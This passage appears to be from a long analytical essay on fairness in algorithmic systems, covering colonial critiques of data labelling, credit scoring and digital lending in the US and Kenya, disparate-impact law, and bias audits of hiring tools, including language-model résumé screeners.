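These findings describe present inequalities. Critics who speak of continuity also need to show that colonial rule helped cause them.

Some of the best evidence comes from the Andes. From 1573 to 1812 Spanish rulers made more than 200 Indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. The economist Melissa Dell, in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), compared districts on either side of the system's boundary. Almost two centuries after the system ended, households in the districts that had supplied the labour consumed about 25% less. Bruhn and Gallego (2012), whom Mohamed and colleagues cite, found that across the Americas, regions where colonisers had relied heavily on exploiting labour tend to be poorer now than other regions of the same country.

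In a more famous but less secure study, published in 2001, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued that Europeans set up extractive institutions where disease killed many settlers, and that these institutions still hold down incomes. The economist David Albouy later pointed out that for 36 of its 64 countries, the study used death rates taken from other countries. The three economists have defended their result.

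An exploitative institution can leave behind factories and roads as well as poverty, so a critic cannot infer its present effect from the past wrong. Dell and Olken (2020) found that places on Java near the sugar factories of a Dutch forced-cultivation system are richer and better educated today than places farther away. Because this comparison is within the island, it does not show that the Javanese gained from Dutch rule overall.

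None of these studies is about algorithms. To connect them with data labelling, a critic would have to show that colonial institutions lowered wages or weakened labour protection in a particular place, and that companies went there for that reason. As partial evidence, Mohamed and colleagues point out that many labellers live in former colonies. But most poor countries are former colonies, so a company that cared only about low wages would usually choose one anyway. Mohamed and colleagues also mention labelling by prisoners and economically vulnerable people. The news reports behind those examples came from Finland and China, which suggests that weak bargaining power can be enough to attract this work.

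Colonial history may still be part of the explanation in Kenya. English is an official language there because of British rule, which probably helps Nairobi win work from American companies. A better test would compare pay and protection in places with similar incomes but different colonial histories.

Branford and Kraft show that one can criticise much of the same conduct without appealing to colonial history. They use Young's theory of structural injustice to explain how ordinary competition between laboratories harms annotators and smaller research groups. A labour inspector could act on their account, or on the Kenyan workers' complaints, without deciding what Britain caused. The history matters more for deciding who owes compensation and for what.

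### Land, agency and local power

Some critics of colonialism object to this use of the idea. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012) that decolonisation means the return of Indigenous land and life. In their view, people who apply the word to other reforms, such as a broader school curriculum, can relieve their guilt without giving anything up. A company that "decolonised" its test data but kept its contracts and profits would be an example.

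Mohamed and colleagues distinguish the end of territorial rule from structural decolonisation, which concerns economics, language and thought, and say they mean the latter. Quijano's theory that colonisers ruled through knowledge as well as land supports the distinction. This reply to Tuck and Yang defends the analysis better than it defends describing reforms as decolonisation. One can trace an unfair contract to colonial history without calling a revised dataset decolonisation. Tuck and Yang's objection is weakest where Indigenous peoples claim control over particular data or decisions, because someone else would then have to give up power.

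In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), the Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts decolonisation as self-government but rejects the demand that Africans discard every idea or institution with a colonial past. He thinks writers who make this demand use colonialism to explain far too much and deny Africans' agency, because Africans have adopted ideas such as constitutional democracy and made them their own.

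The litigation in Kenya illustrates the point about agency. The petitioners in the Tigray case are two Ethiopians and a Kenyan organisation, the Katiba Institute, and they rely on the bill of rights in Kenya's constitution. They are using a court system with British origins to hold an American company to account. Birhane's 2020 claim that algorithmic colonialism rarely meets resistance is harder to maintain now.

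On explanation, Quijano can reply that coloniality was never supposed to be the only cause of domination. That is a fair answer, but critics still have to show when coloniality is the cause. If low pay for labelling data counts as coloniality in Nairobi but not in a Finnish prison, they have to trace the history that makes the difference.

Governments and elites in poorer countries also make choices. According to Atieno and colleagues, Sama raised its legal trouble with Kenya's president. They also report at least 12 publicly documented engagements between Kenya and global technology companies since 2023, though much of the detail is hidden from the public. Gathimba argues that the government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. In India, the anti-caste leaders B. R. Ambedkar and Periyar held that colonialism began before the British arrived. Sambasivan and colleagues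 draw on this tradition, in which decolonisation starts with removing the privileges of dominant castes.

Quijano's theory allows for the role of domestic elites, since he described modern imperialism as an association between the dominant groups of unequal countries. A Kenyan government that helps an American company fits that description well, but it fits Birhane's account of a Western "algorithmic invasion" less well.

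The colonial argument fits Chinese suppliers less easily. Birhane notes that Harare has introduced facial recognition, which Zimbabwe's government obtained from China. *Foreign Policy* reported in 2018 that the supplier, CloudWalk, wanted images of African faces to improve its software. Couldry and Mejias can include this case because they count China as a centre of data colonialism. Quijano's concept of coloniality rests on a racial order that Europeans created, and a deal between two governments outside Europe belongs to that order only indirectly. If critics apply the term to every powerful exporter, it will mean little more than domination.

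Defenders of AI in poorer countries also point to local benefits. Birhane agrees that these exist, and gives the example of a model that a Kenyan researcher and her team built to detect disease in cassava plants. Birhane rejects the business model of the large monopolies, not AI itself. The jobs in Nairobi are also a benefit, so losing 1,108 of them was bad news.

But a job can leave a worker better off and still pay an unfairly small share of what the work is worth. To judge whether the share is fair, one would want to know what the workers would accept if they could bargain without fear of losing the client. The ruling on unions may provide some evidence, because it lets outsourced workers in Kenya negotiate together.

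## Credit: how past exclusion becomes present risk

Blaming a present inequality on a past wrong requires tracing the history that connects them. Researchers have traced much of this history for lending in the United States, from federal housing policy in the 1930s to the credit scores lenders use today.

### From redlining to a thin file

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, mapped more than 200 cities and graded their neighbourhoods by lending risk. It coloured the lowest grade red and usually gave that grade to neighbourhoods with many Black residents. "Redlining" has come to mean denying credit to an area because of who lives there.

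*The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) compares places on either side of the map boundaries, and cities just above and below 40,000 people, the population above which HOLC drew maps. Both comparisons suggest that the maps reduced home ownership and house values for decades. Other economic historians, led by Price Fishback, put more of the blame on the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages. They found that it avoided Black borrowers and inner-city neighbourhoods from the start, before it could have relied on the maps.

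A home is the main asset of most American families, so exclusion from mortgages also limited what parents could pass on to their children. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, the median white family had $285,000 in wealth and the median Black family had $44,900. Redlining is only one of many causes of that gap, along with slavery and unequal wages.

Demographic parity would show a resulting difference in loan approvals, but not its origin. Equal opportunity can miss the difference because it compares approval rates only among people who would repay, and a family without savings is more likely to default after losing a job.

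Wealth also affects what lenders know. Credit bureaus have long recorded mortgage payments but not most rent, so a homeowner builds a credit history by paying for housing and a tenant usually does not. Lenders call a credit history with few recorded loans a thin file. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, estimated that 15% of Black and Hispanic adults had no credit file at all, compared with 9% of white adults. It has since sharply lowered its estimate of how many adults nationwide have no file. A metric that covers only applicants with scores leaves out anyone whose file is missing or too thin to score.

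### What thin files do to scores

A thin credit file can keep people from getting loans even if they are as likely to repay as anyone else. Suppose the hypothetical two-group lender also serves a group C, in which 80% would repay, as in group A. Because the files in group C are thin, the score does a poor job of separating people who would repay from people who wouldn't. The 800 people in the high band repay at a rate of 84%, and the 200 in the low band at 64%. The lender needs a rate of 86% to break even, so it approves nobody in group C, although 800 of the 1,000 people would repay.

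The score is still calibrated, because each person's estimated chance of repayment is right given what the lender knows. Testing for equal opportunity would reveal the problem, because the true-positive rate is 0% in group C and 90% in group A. But the lender could not calculate group C's rate from its own records, because it never lends to that group and so never learns who would have repaid.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this effect with the credit reports of 50 million Americans. To estimate whether refused mortgage applicants would have repaid, they looked at how the same people handled other debts, such as car loans. They judged a widely used credit score by how well it ranked people who later defaulted below people who did not, and found it 7% to 9% less accurate for minority or low-income applicants.

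Blattner and Nelson then tried to narrow the accuracy gap by training a separate model for each group, giving minority borrowers more weight in training, and using machine learning on hundreds of features. None of these changes helped much. Differences in credit files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults, explained about half of the gap. Blattner and Nelson attribute the rest partly to how creditors report defaults and partly to default being harder to predict in some groups.

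In health care, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a diabetes model without race would fail to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients who should have it. Adding race to the model corrects that error, whereas correcting errors in credit models requires changing what the bureaus record.

Blattner and Nelson also simulated a mortgage market in which scores were equally precise for everyone, holding each group's actual default risk fixed. Gaps in approval rates shrank by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders had refused even though lending to them made economic sense. The remaining gap reflects other differences, including real differences in default risk. The simulation leaves out interest rates and includes no method for making scores equally precise, so it estimates the effect of poor information rather than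 of any particular reform.

Blattner and Nelson point out that the problem sustains itself, because a person who is refused credit gets no chance to build the record that would justify the next loan.

### Who gains from better prediction

*Predictably Unequal?*, by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), examined who benefits when lenders adopt machine learning. They predicted default on nearly ten million US mortgages with both a traditional statistical model and a machine-learning model. Estimated risk was lower under the machine-learning model for roughly 65% of white and Asian borrowers, but for only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

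Fuster and colleagues found that most of the difference arose because a flexible model captures more complicated relationships between a borrower's circumstances and default. Little of it arose because the new model inferred race from other features, so removing proxies for race would not remove most of the effect. The study takes borrowers' circumstances, such as income and the size of the loan relative to the house price, as given.

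In a simulation of the resulting market, slightly more people got loans and the gap in approval rates narrowed a little, but the gap in interest rates grew. An auditor who checked only demographic parity in approvals would have recorded an improvement.

### The price of a loan

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied interest rates on mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that take on the risk of default. These companies charge lenders a fee from a table based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of that table present the lender with the same credit risk, so credit risk should not explain a difference in their interest rates.

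In the 2019 version of the study, Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more on mortgages to buy a home and 0.036 points more on refinancing. On a $200,000 loan, the home-purchase gap comes to about $158 a year. The gaps were about 40% smaller at online lenders than at traditional ones. In the version published in 2022, online lenders no longer had smaller gaps on these loans, but they still did on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The authors estimate that the gaps cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year in total.

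This design attributes none of the price gap to default risk. The study suggests that lenders charge more where they face less competition or where borrowers are less likely to shop around. An auditor could find this by comparing the interest rates of borrowers with the same risk, but not by checking whether approval rates and error rates are equal.

Bhutta and Hizmo's *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021) is a serious challenge to this result. It uses data on points, the upfront payments borrowers can make in return for a lower rate. In their sample of federally insured loans, minority borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and the two differences cancelled out. Lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points. If minority borrowers chose higher rates because they had less cash, the gap in rates is another result of the gap in wealth rather than of unequal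 treatment by lenders.

### When equal approvals lower a group's scores

A lender could approve more people from the disadvantaged group. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what would happen to those borrowers afterwards. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's score on average only if they have more than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

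The two-group lender can be put through the same test. It approves 400 of the 1,000 people in group B. Suppose it now raises that number to match group A on one of two metrics, leaving group A's approvals unchanged:

| Policy for group B | Approved | Repay | Default | Average change in score | Lender's profit on group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band only | 400 | 360 | 40 | +21 | 120 |
| Demographic parity | 800 | 520 | 280 | −3 | −1,160 |
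| Equal opportunity | 850 | 540 | 310 | −6 | −1,320 |

Under demographic parity, the additional borrowers' 160 repayments add 12,000 points to Group B's total score, and their 240 defaults remove 36,000. The group gets twice as many loans, but its average score falls below where it started.

A lender trying to keep as much profit as possible would instead comply by refusing half of group A's good applicants, which costs far less than making bad loans to group B. Raising group B's approvals would be cheaper only if group A were about 11 times as large. This matches a theorem in the paper showing that demographic parity does this kind of damage when the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population.

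Liu and colleagues also ran the simulation on about 300,000 real credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the lender four times, but not ten times, what a repaid loan earned. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either case, unlike in the table above. They proved that neither metric is always safer, because the result depends on how scores are distributed in each group.

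The model assumes that a refusal does not hurt the applicant's score, which favours cautious lending. It also assumes that the lender measures risk correctly. Liu and colleagues showed that fairness criteria help in more cases if the lender underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. The case for equalizing approvals is therefore stronger when scores are biased than when they accurately reflect hardship.

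They propose instead choosing the loans that most raise the group's average score while limiting the lender's lost profit. Suppose 200 of the 600 people in group B's low band each have a 75% chance of repaying. Lending to them would cost the lender 150 of its 360 units of profit but would raise the group's average gain from 21 points to almost 25. No parity metric identifies those 200 people as the ones to approve.

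### Longer-run effects

Newer work has found cases where a fairer policy eventually recovers its cost. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, used the same kind of credit data but let borrowers return for another loan. Lending to an applicant just below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing today. If that person repays, their score rises and they become a profitable customer next time.

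They gave the lender an objective that combined its losses with the refusal rate of the worse-off group, and varied the weight on each. A default cost five times what a repaid loan earned. Repayments and defaults changed scores by the same amounts as in the earlier study, and a refusal lowered a score by 50 points. When fairness had less than about 19% of the weight, a fairer policy could have made at least one side better off without making either worse off. At that weight, the cutoff for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, and the cutoff for white applicants did not change.

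The result depends on what the lender tries to equalize. When it tried to shrink the gap between the groups, it also refused more white applicants. They were most of its customers, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness. Valdrighi and colleagues also found that if the lender counts refusing someone who would have repaid as a mistake, it can appear to improve when its borrowers default, because their lower scores make the next refusal look correct.

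The optimistic result assumes that a borrower whose score rises has become more likely to repay. A loan that pays for training might do that. But if repayment only shows that the borrower was already reliable, the lender has learned something and the borrower's circumstances haven't changed. The model also covers only one return visit and assumes it is to the same lender.

Even fair decisions may not prevent a gap from forming between groups over generations. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) modelled two identical groups competing for college places. The college admits the best-qualified applicants and satisfies equalized odds in every round. Gaps between the groups still arise by chance, then fade. But if members of the group that is ahead get even a slight extra advantage outside college, such as better connections, the gap becomes permanent.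 The model contains no credit data, but parents' help with a deposit could work in the same way, and equalized odds at the point of selection does not remove that advantage.

### Digital lending in Kenya

Kenya is a test of whether the colonial argument explains modern lending. Colonial law there restricted credit by race, making it hard for lenders to enforce larger debts against Africans. Today millions of Kenyans borrow small sums by phone, often without collateral or a bank credit history.

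This industry has both Kenyan and foreign owners, who profit from information that borrowers cannot easily take elsewhere. In 2012 the Commercial Bank of Africa, a Kenyan bank, launched the loan service M-Shwari with the phone company Safaricom. Safaricom's largest shareholders have been the British Vodafone group and the Kenyan government, which agreed in December 2025 to sell part of its stake to Vodafone's South African subsidiary. M-Shwari scores new customers using Safaricom's phone and mobile-money records. Competitors such as Tala and Branch, both based in California, have instead asked borrowers for access to data on their phones.

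Loans are expensive whoever owns the lender. M-Shwari charged 7.5% for a 30-day loan, or about 90% a year if a borrower renewed it every month. In a survey published in 2018 by CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion, about half of Kenyan digital borrowers said they had repaid late and 12% said they had defaulted. The consultancy MicroSave reported that 2.2 million Kenyans had fallen behind on digital loans taken between 2016 and 2018. About half of them owed less than $10, but even a default that small could damage a person's credit record.

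There is also good evidence that these loans can help borrowers. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack, 2021) compared people just above and just below M-Shwari's score cutoff, who were alike except that only those above it could borrow. Households that qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to cut spending on things like medicine or schooling after a setback such as an illness. The loans did not replace other borrowing. The finding applies to people near the cutoff of one bank-run service and may not hold for costlier apps.

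Kenya has since tightened its rules. In 2020 the central bank barred unregulated digital lenders from reporting defaulters to credit bureaus and stopped lenders from blacklisting people over debts below 1,000 shillings. Regulations in 2022 required digital lenders to obtain a licence and forbade them to shame borrowers by contacting people listed in the borrowers' phones. In 2023 the data protection regulator fined one app company nearly three million shillings for doing this. A law passed in December 2024 extended the licence requirement to other lenders that do not take deposits, and by late 2025 the central bank had licensed more than 150 digital lenders.

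The colonial account describes the concentration of data and the foreign share of the profits. It explains the prices much less well, since a Kenyan bank also charged 90% a year, and no study has connected today's prices or defaults to the colonial credit laws. Fairness metrics don't explain the prices either, and a lender could satisfy one by approving men and women at equal rates while charging both 90% a year and phoning their relatives.

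### Disparate impact in US lending law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other traits. From 1977 its main regulation, Regulation B, recognised disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a lender could break the law with a neutral rule that hurt a protected group, unless the rule met a legitimate business need that no less harmful method would meet equally well.

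In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in regulation and enforcement. That November, the CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B, and it finalised the change in April 2026. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

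According to the accounting firm KPMG (2026), the bureau concluded from the statute's wording that discrimination "on the basis of" a trait does not refer to an action's effects. NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the rule, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court has interpreted similar wording in employment law to cover disparate impact, and that Congress had those cases in mind. Courts may not accept the bureau's reading, since they no longer have to defer to an agency's view of an unclear statute.

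Under the new text, a neutral criterion breaks the rule only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy to favour or disadvantage a group. A lender is still liable for using postcodes to avoid Black applicants, but not for using a score that works badly for people with little credit history, even if it had alternatives. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which prevents one form of reparative lending.

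Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court recognised in 2015, even though the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on the subject. For credit cards, car loans and student loans, borrowers may have to rely on state law. In 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, whose model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The state said that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The case shows how a history of unequal schooling can affect an applicant's score through data about their college.

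Both sides have gone to court. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued to overturn the federal rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second suit, filed on 29 October by the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers. Lenders are fighting a state rule. In *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, Romero (2026) reports the association's argument that New Jersey is pushing its members towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids.

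### Should lenders answer for gaps they did not create?

The lenders' complaint has some merit. A bank did not cause the wealth gap, and if regulators judge it by its approval rates, its simplest defence is to adjust those rates by race. Doing so would lose the two-group lender 1,160 units on group B and lower the borrowers' scores.

But the legal test that the CFPB abandoned was whether the lender could have met its business need with a smaller gap in approval rates, so it did not require equal rates. Suppose rent records would let the two-group lender find 100 people in group B's low band who repay at 90%. Lending to them would add 30 units of profit, before the cost of the records, and would raise the group's average score. A lender that ignored those records would be responsible for that part of the gap, even though it had no part in redlining. Blattner and Nelson's findings suggest that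 many such borrowers exist, but not that any one lender could identify them cheaply.

Competition also discourages lenders from testing whether people with thin credit files would repay. A bank that lends to one of them creates a repayment record that every other bank can then use, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. This weakens the claim that profit alone will close the gap. The plaintiffs in the October lawsuit come close to making that claim when they cite an estimate that lenders could bring in $2 billion more in revenue a year, before any losses from default, by serving Black customers at the same rates as white ones. The incentive to wait is also a reason for governments to share the cost, for example by requiring credit bureaus to record rent or by guaranteeing first loans.

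The case for holding a lender liable is strongest when it charges some borrowers more for the same risk or ignores information it could use at little cost. The case is weakest when the gap between groups reflects differences in family wealth, because the lender can close that gap only by making loans that borrowers will probably default on. Outside housing, the 2026 rule treats both situations the same way, and federal regulators no longer ask whether a lender could have made the same profit with a smaller gap.

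## Hiring: what a passed bias audit does not show

Disparate impact is more firmly established in American employment law than in lending law, because Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, despite the April 2025 executive order. Employers and software vendors therefore have a reason to commission bias audits, which test a deployed system for differences in outcome or error between groups. Most audits compare selection rates, the share of each group that gets through a stage of hiring.

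### From the advertisement to the offer

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) divides hiring into four stages. An employer gathers a pool of candidates, for example by advertising, then screens them, interviews some and chooses whom to hire. Employers now use algorithms throughout this process.

The usual test of selection rates is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978. An employer may face a disparate impact claim if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest rate. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and screening software advances 60 of the men and 21 of the women. The rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio is 0.70 and the software fails. If it had advanced 24 women, it would have passed with a ratio of 0.80.

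The rule is a looser form of demographic parity. Failing it does not settle a case, because the court still has to consider business need and less harmful alternatives, as it would in a lending case.

A bias audit's calculation includes only people who applied. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook without choosing an audience by race or sex. Facebook's delivery system still showed ads for lumber jobs to audiences that were up to 90% male and ads for supermarket cashiers to audiences that were up to 85% female. If a lumber company attracts 90 men and 10 women this way and interviews half of each group, the ratio of their selection rates is a perfect 1.

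Small gaps can also build up across stages. Here is an invented employer that passes the rule three times:

| Stage | Men remaining | Women remaining | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Passed the résumé screen | 500 | 420 | 0.84 |
| Passed the video interview | 200 | 147 | 0.88 |
| Received an offer | 100 | 63 | 0.86 |

Of the applicants, 10% of the men and 6.3% of the women receive offers, a ratio of 0.63. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should check the whole process first, which would reveal this gap. An auditor hired to check only the résumé software would report a ratio of 0.84.

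### How human recruiters compare

Recruiters discriminated long before they had software. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger version, published in 2022 as *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies, which contacted roughly a quarter of the applicants. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Men and women were contacted at about the same rate on average, but only because some companies favoured men and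 others favoured women.

The callback ratio in the 2004 experiment was about 0.67, which would fail the four-fifths rule. In the larger experiment it was a little above 0.9, which would pass, although the experiment clearly showed that employers treated identical applicants differently.

Racial gaps tended to be smaller at companies with more centralised recruiting. This gives some support to the view that a standard procedure, including an algorithm, can restrain individual prejudice. The finding is only a correlation, however, and Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues concluded in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) that nobody had yet established whether algorithmic hiring is less biased than older methods.

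### Whether the tools measure anything

An employer that shortlisted people by lottery would normally pass the four-fifths rule if enough people applied. Passing is therefore no evidence of a test's validity, the extent to which it measures something relevant to the job.

In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments, such as questionnaires, games and recorded video interviews. Fifteen vendors mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or the effects of their own products on different groups. All the vendors that made concrete claims about removing bias relied on equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule. Few vendors explained whether or how they had validated their assessments. The survey covers only what companies chose to publish, and their practices may have changed since.

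The law helps explain this pattern. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer has to validate a test only if it has a disparate impact. Several vendors described building a model, comparing its results across groups, changing the model if they found a gap, and retesting it. Once the ratio passes, the employer no longer has a legal duty to show that the model works.

Raghavan and colleagues also saw a benefit in these methods, which make it easy to search for a model that is nearly as accurate and has a smaller gap. A court might then hold an employer liable for not searching, since applicants could point to such a model as a less harmful alternative.

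Eight of the vendors built assessments from data about a client's past and current employees. These data do not show how rejected applicants would have performed. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Li, Raymond and Bergman tested a partial solution on a Fortune 500 company's recruiting records. Their algorithm gave extra credit to candidates about whom its predictions were uncertain. It chose a better and more diverse group of candidates for interview than the company's recruiters had. A standard algorithm also improved on the recruiters' hiring rate, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

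Independent tests of commercial products have been less encouraging. In 2021 journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested Retorio's video tool, which estimates personality. Its scores changed when a bookshelf appeared in the background and when an actress put on glasses or a headscarf. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an interview app that gave a reporter 6 out of 9 for English competency after she answered every question in German. Rhea and colleagues (2022) tested two products that infer personality from résumés and found that one of them, Crystal, often gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text.

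These tests cover a few products, some of which have since changed, so they can't establish how common such failures are. Still, they reveal a kind of unfairness that selection rates can miss. If men and women own bookshelves at equal rates, a tool that rewards bookshelves can pass every comparison between them and still reject good candidates arbitrarily.

Even a careful audit may not test whether a hiring tool predicts job performance. Pymetrics, which had advertised its system as free of bias, paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit it. In the audit, published in 2021, they examined the company's code and data and confirmed that the system enforced the four-fifths rule, as the company claimed. They did not examine whether the company's games predict how well people do a job.

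### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen people only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and notify candidates. The audit covers sex and race or ethnicity but not age or disability. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

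If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, object that this comparison can miss differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The published ratio is 1, yet an employer that interviews the top 20 will interview no women. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the law leaves open whether the auditor must test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. For the invented employer above, the published ratio would be 0.84 or 0.63, depending on that choice.

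Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024), for which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, found 18 reports and 13 notices. The 373 employers without a published report had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months.

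In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 when they rechecked the same companies. The city has agreed to adopt most of the review's recommendations. The law's record so far is better evidence about weak disclosure rules than about what compulsory audits could achieve.

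Other jurisdictions have put more weight on employers' liability. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that requires employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026, which was still the planned date in March (HR Dive, 2026).

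The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so developers must assess whether their systems comply and monitor them, and employers must provide human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A separate ban on systems that infer emotions at work has applied since February 2025 and affects some video interview tools.

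### Language models as résumé screeners

Newer audits test large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the fictitious-résumé experiment with 14 models in place of employers. They wrote 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively white, and the model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

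The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, approved only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.1% of the total. Gao and colleagues call this larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points, using an estimate that compares applicants within the same employer. The model's gap is almost identical to the 2.1 points Kline, Rose and Walters reported as their main result.

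Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants by between 0.4 and 3.0 points and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that the bias reversed because companies now give models extra training to make them behave acceptably. They consider the reversed bias unfair too.

Other audits reached different results. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that rank résumés by how closely their text resembles a job description. Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide whether to interview candidates after adding details to the prompt, such as a real company's name and a description of its culture.

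| Audit | Task | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, models since 2024 | Yes or no to one candidate | No gap, or Black applicants favoured | No gap, or women favoured |
| An and colleagues | Score for each résumé | Black men scored lower | Women scored higher |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranking by similarity of text | White names favoured in 85% of tests | Female names favoured in 11% of tests |
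| Karvonen and Marks | Interview decision in a realistic setting | Black applicants favoured | Women favoured |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. Wilson and Caliskan's models do not hold conversations, so they had not received the training that chatbots get. The age of the models cannot explain everything, because An and colleagues found lower scores for Black men in a study that included several 2024 models. Gao and colleagues' racial comparison combines men and women, so an advantage for Black women could hide a penalty for Black men.

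Karvonen and Marks found that models that showed little bias in a simple test developed gaps of up to 12 percentage points when the instructions included realistic details, such as an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An audit of a model on its own may therefore reveal little about how it behaves inside an employer's system.

Paired tests measure the effect of the name alone, while the four-fifths rule compares groups' overall selection rates. A gap of three percentage points caused only by the name passes the rule whenever the favoured group's selection rate is at least about 15%. A tool that ignores names can still fail the rule if the groups' résumés differ, for example because of unequal schooling.

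*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared groups of real applicants instead of pairs. Employees of the vendor Eightfold wrote the paper and found that the company's own matching model had a lowest racial ratio of 0.957, against 0.809 for the best language model. Eightfold had an obvious interest in that result. Plaintiffs suing the company allege that it compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, a claim that no such ratio could resolve.

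Some unfairness in résumé screening has nothing to do with protected groups. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found that language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves. In their simulations, applicants who used the employer's model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

### What lies outside the audit

Critics argue that automated screening falls mostly on people applying for low-paid jobs, while candidates for senior posts meet a human. In *Essential Work* (2021), the research group Upturn provided some evidence by applying for hourly jobs at 15 large employers around Washington, DC. Applicants often had to take personality or judgment tests with no clear connection to the work, and they received little or no explanation of the results. The study did not include senior jobs, so it cannot show whether low-paid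 applicants face these systems more than others do. Screening software has also spread well beyond hourly work. Workday, a large supplier, reportedly has two-thirds of the Fortune 500 as customers.

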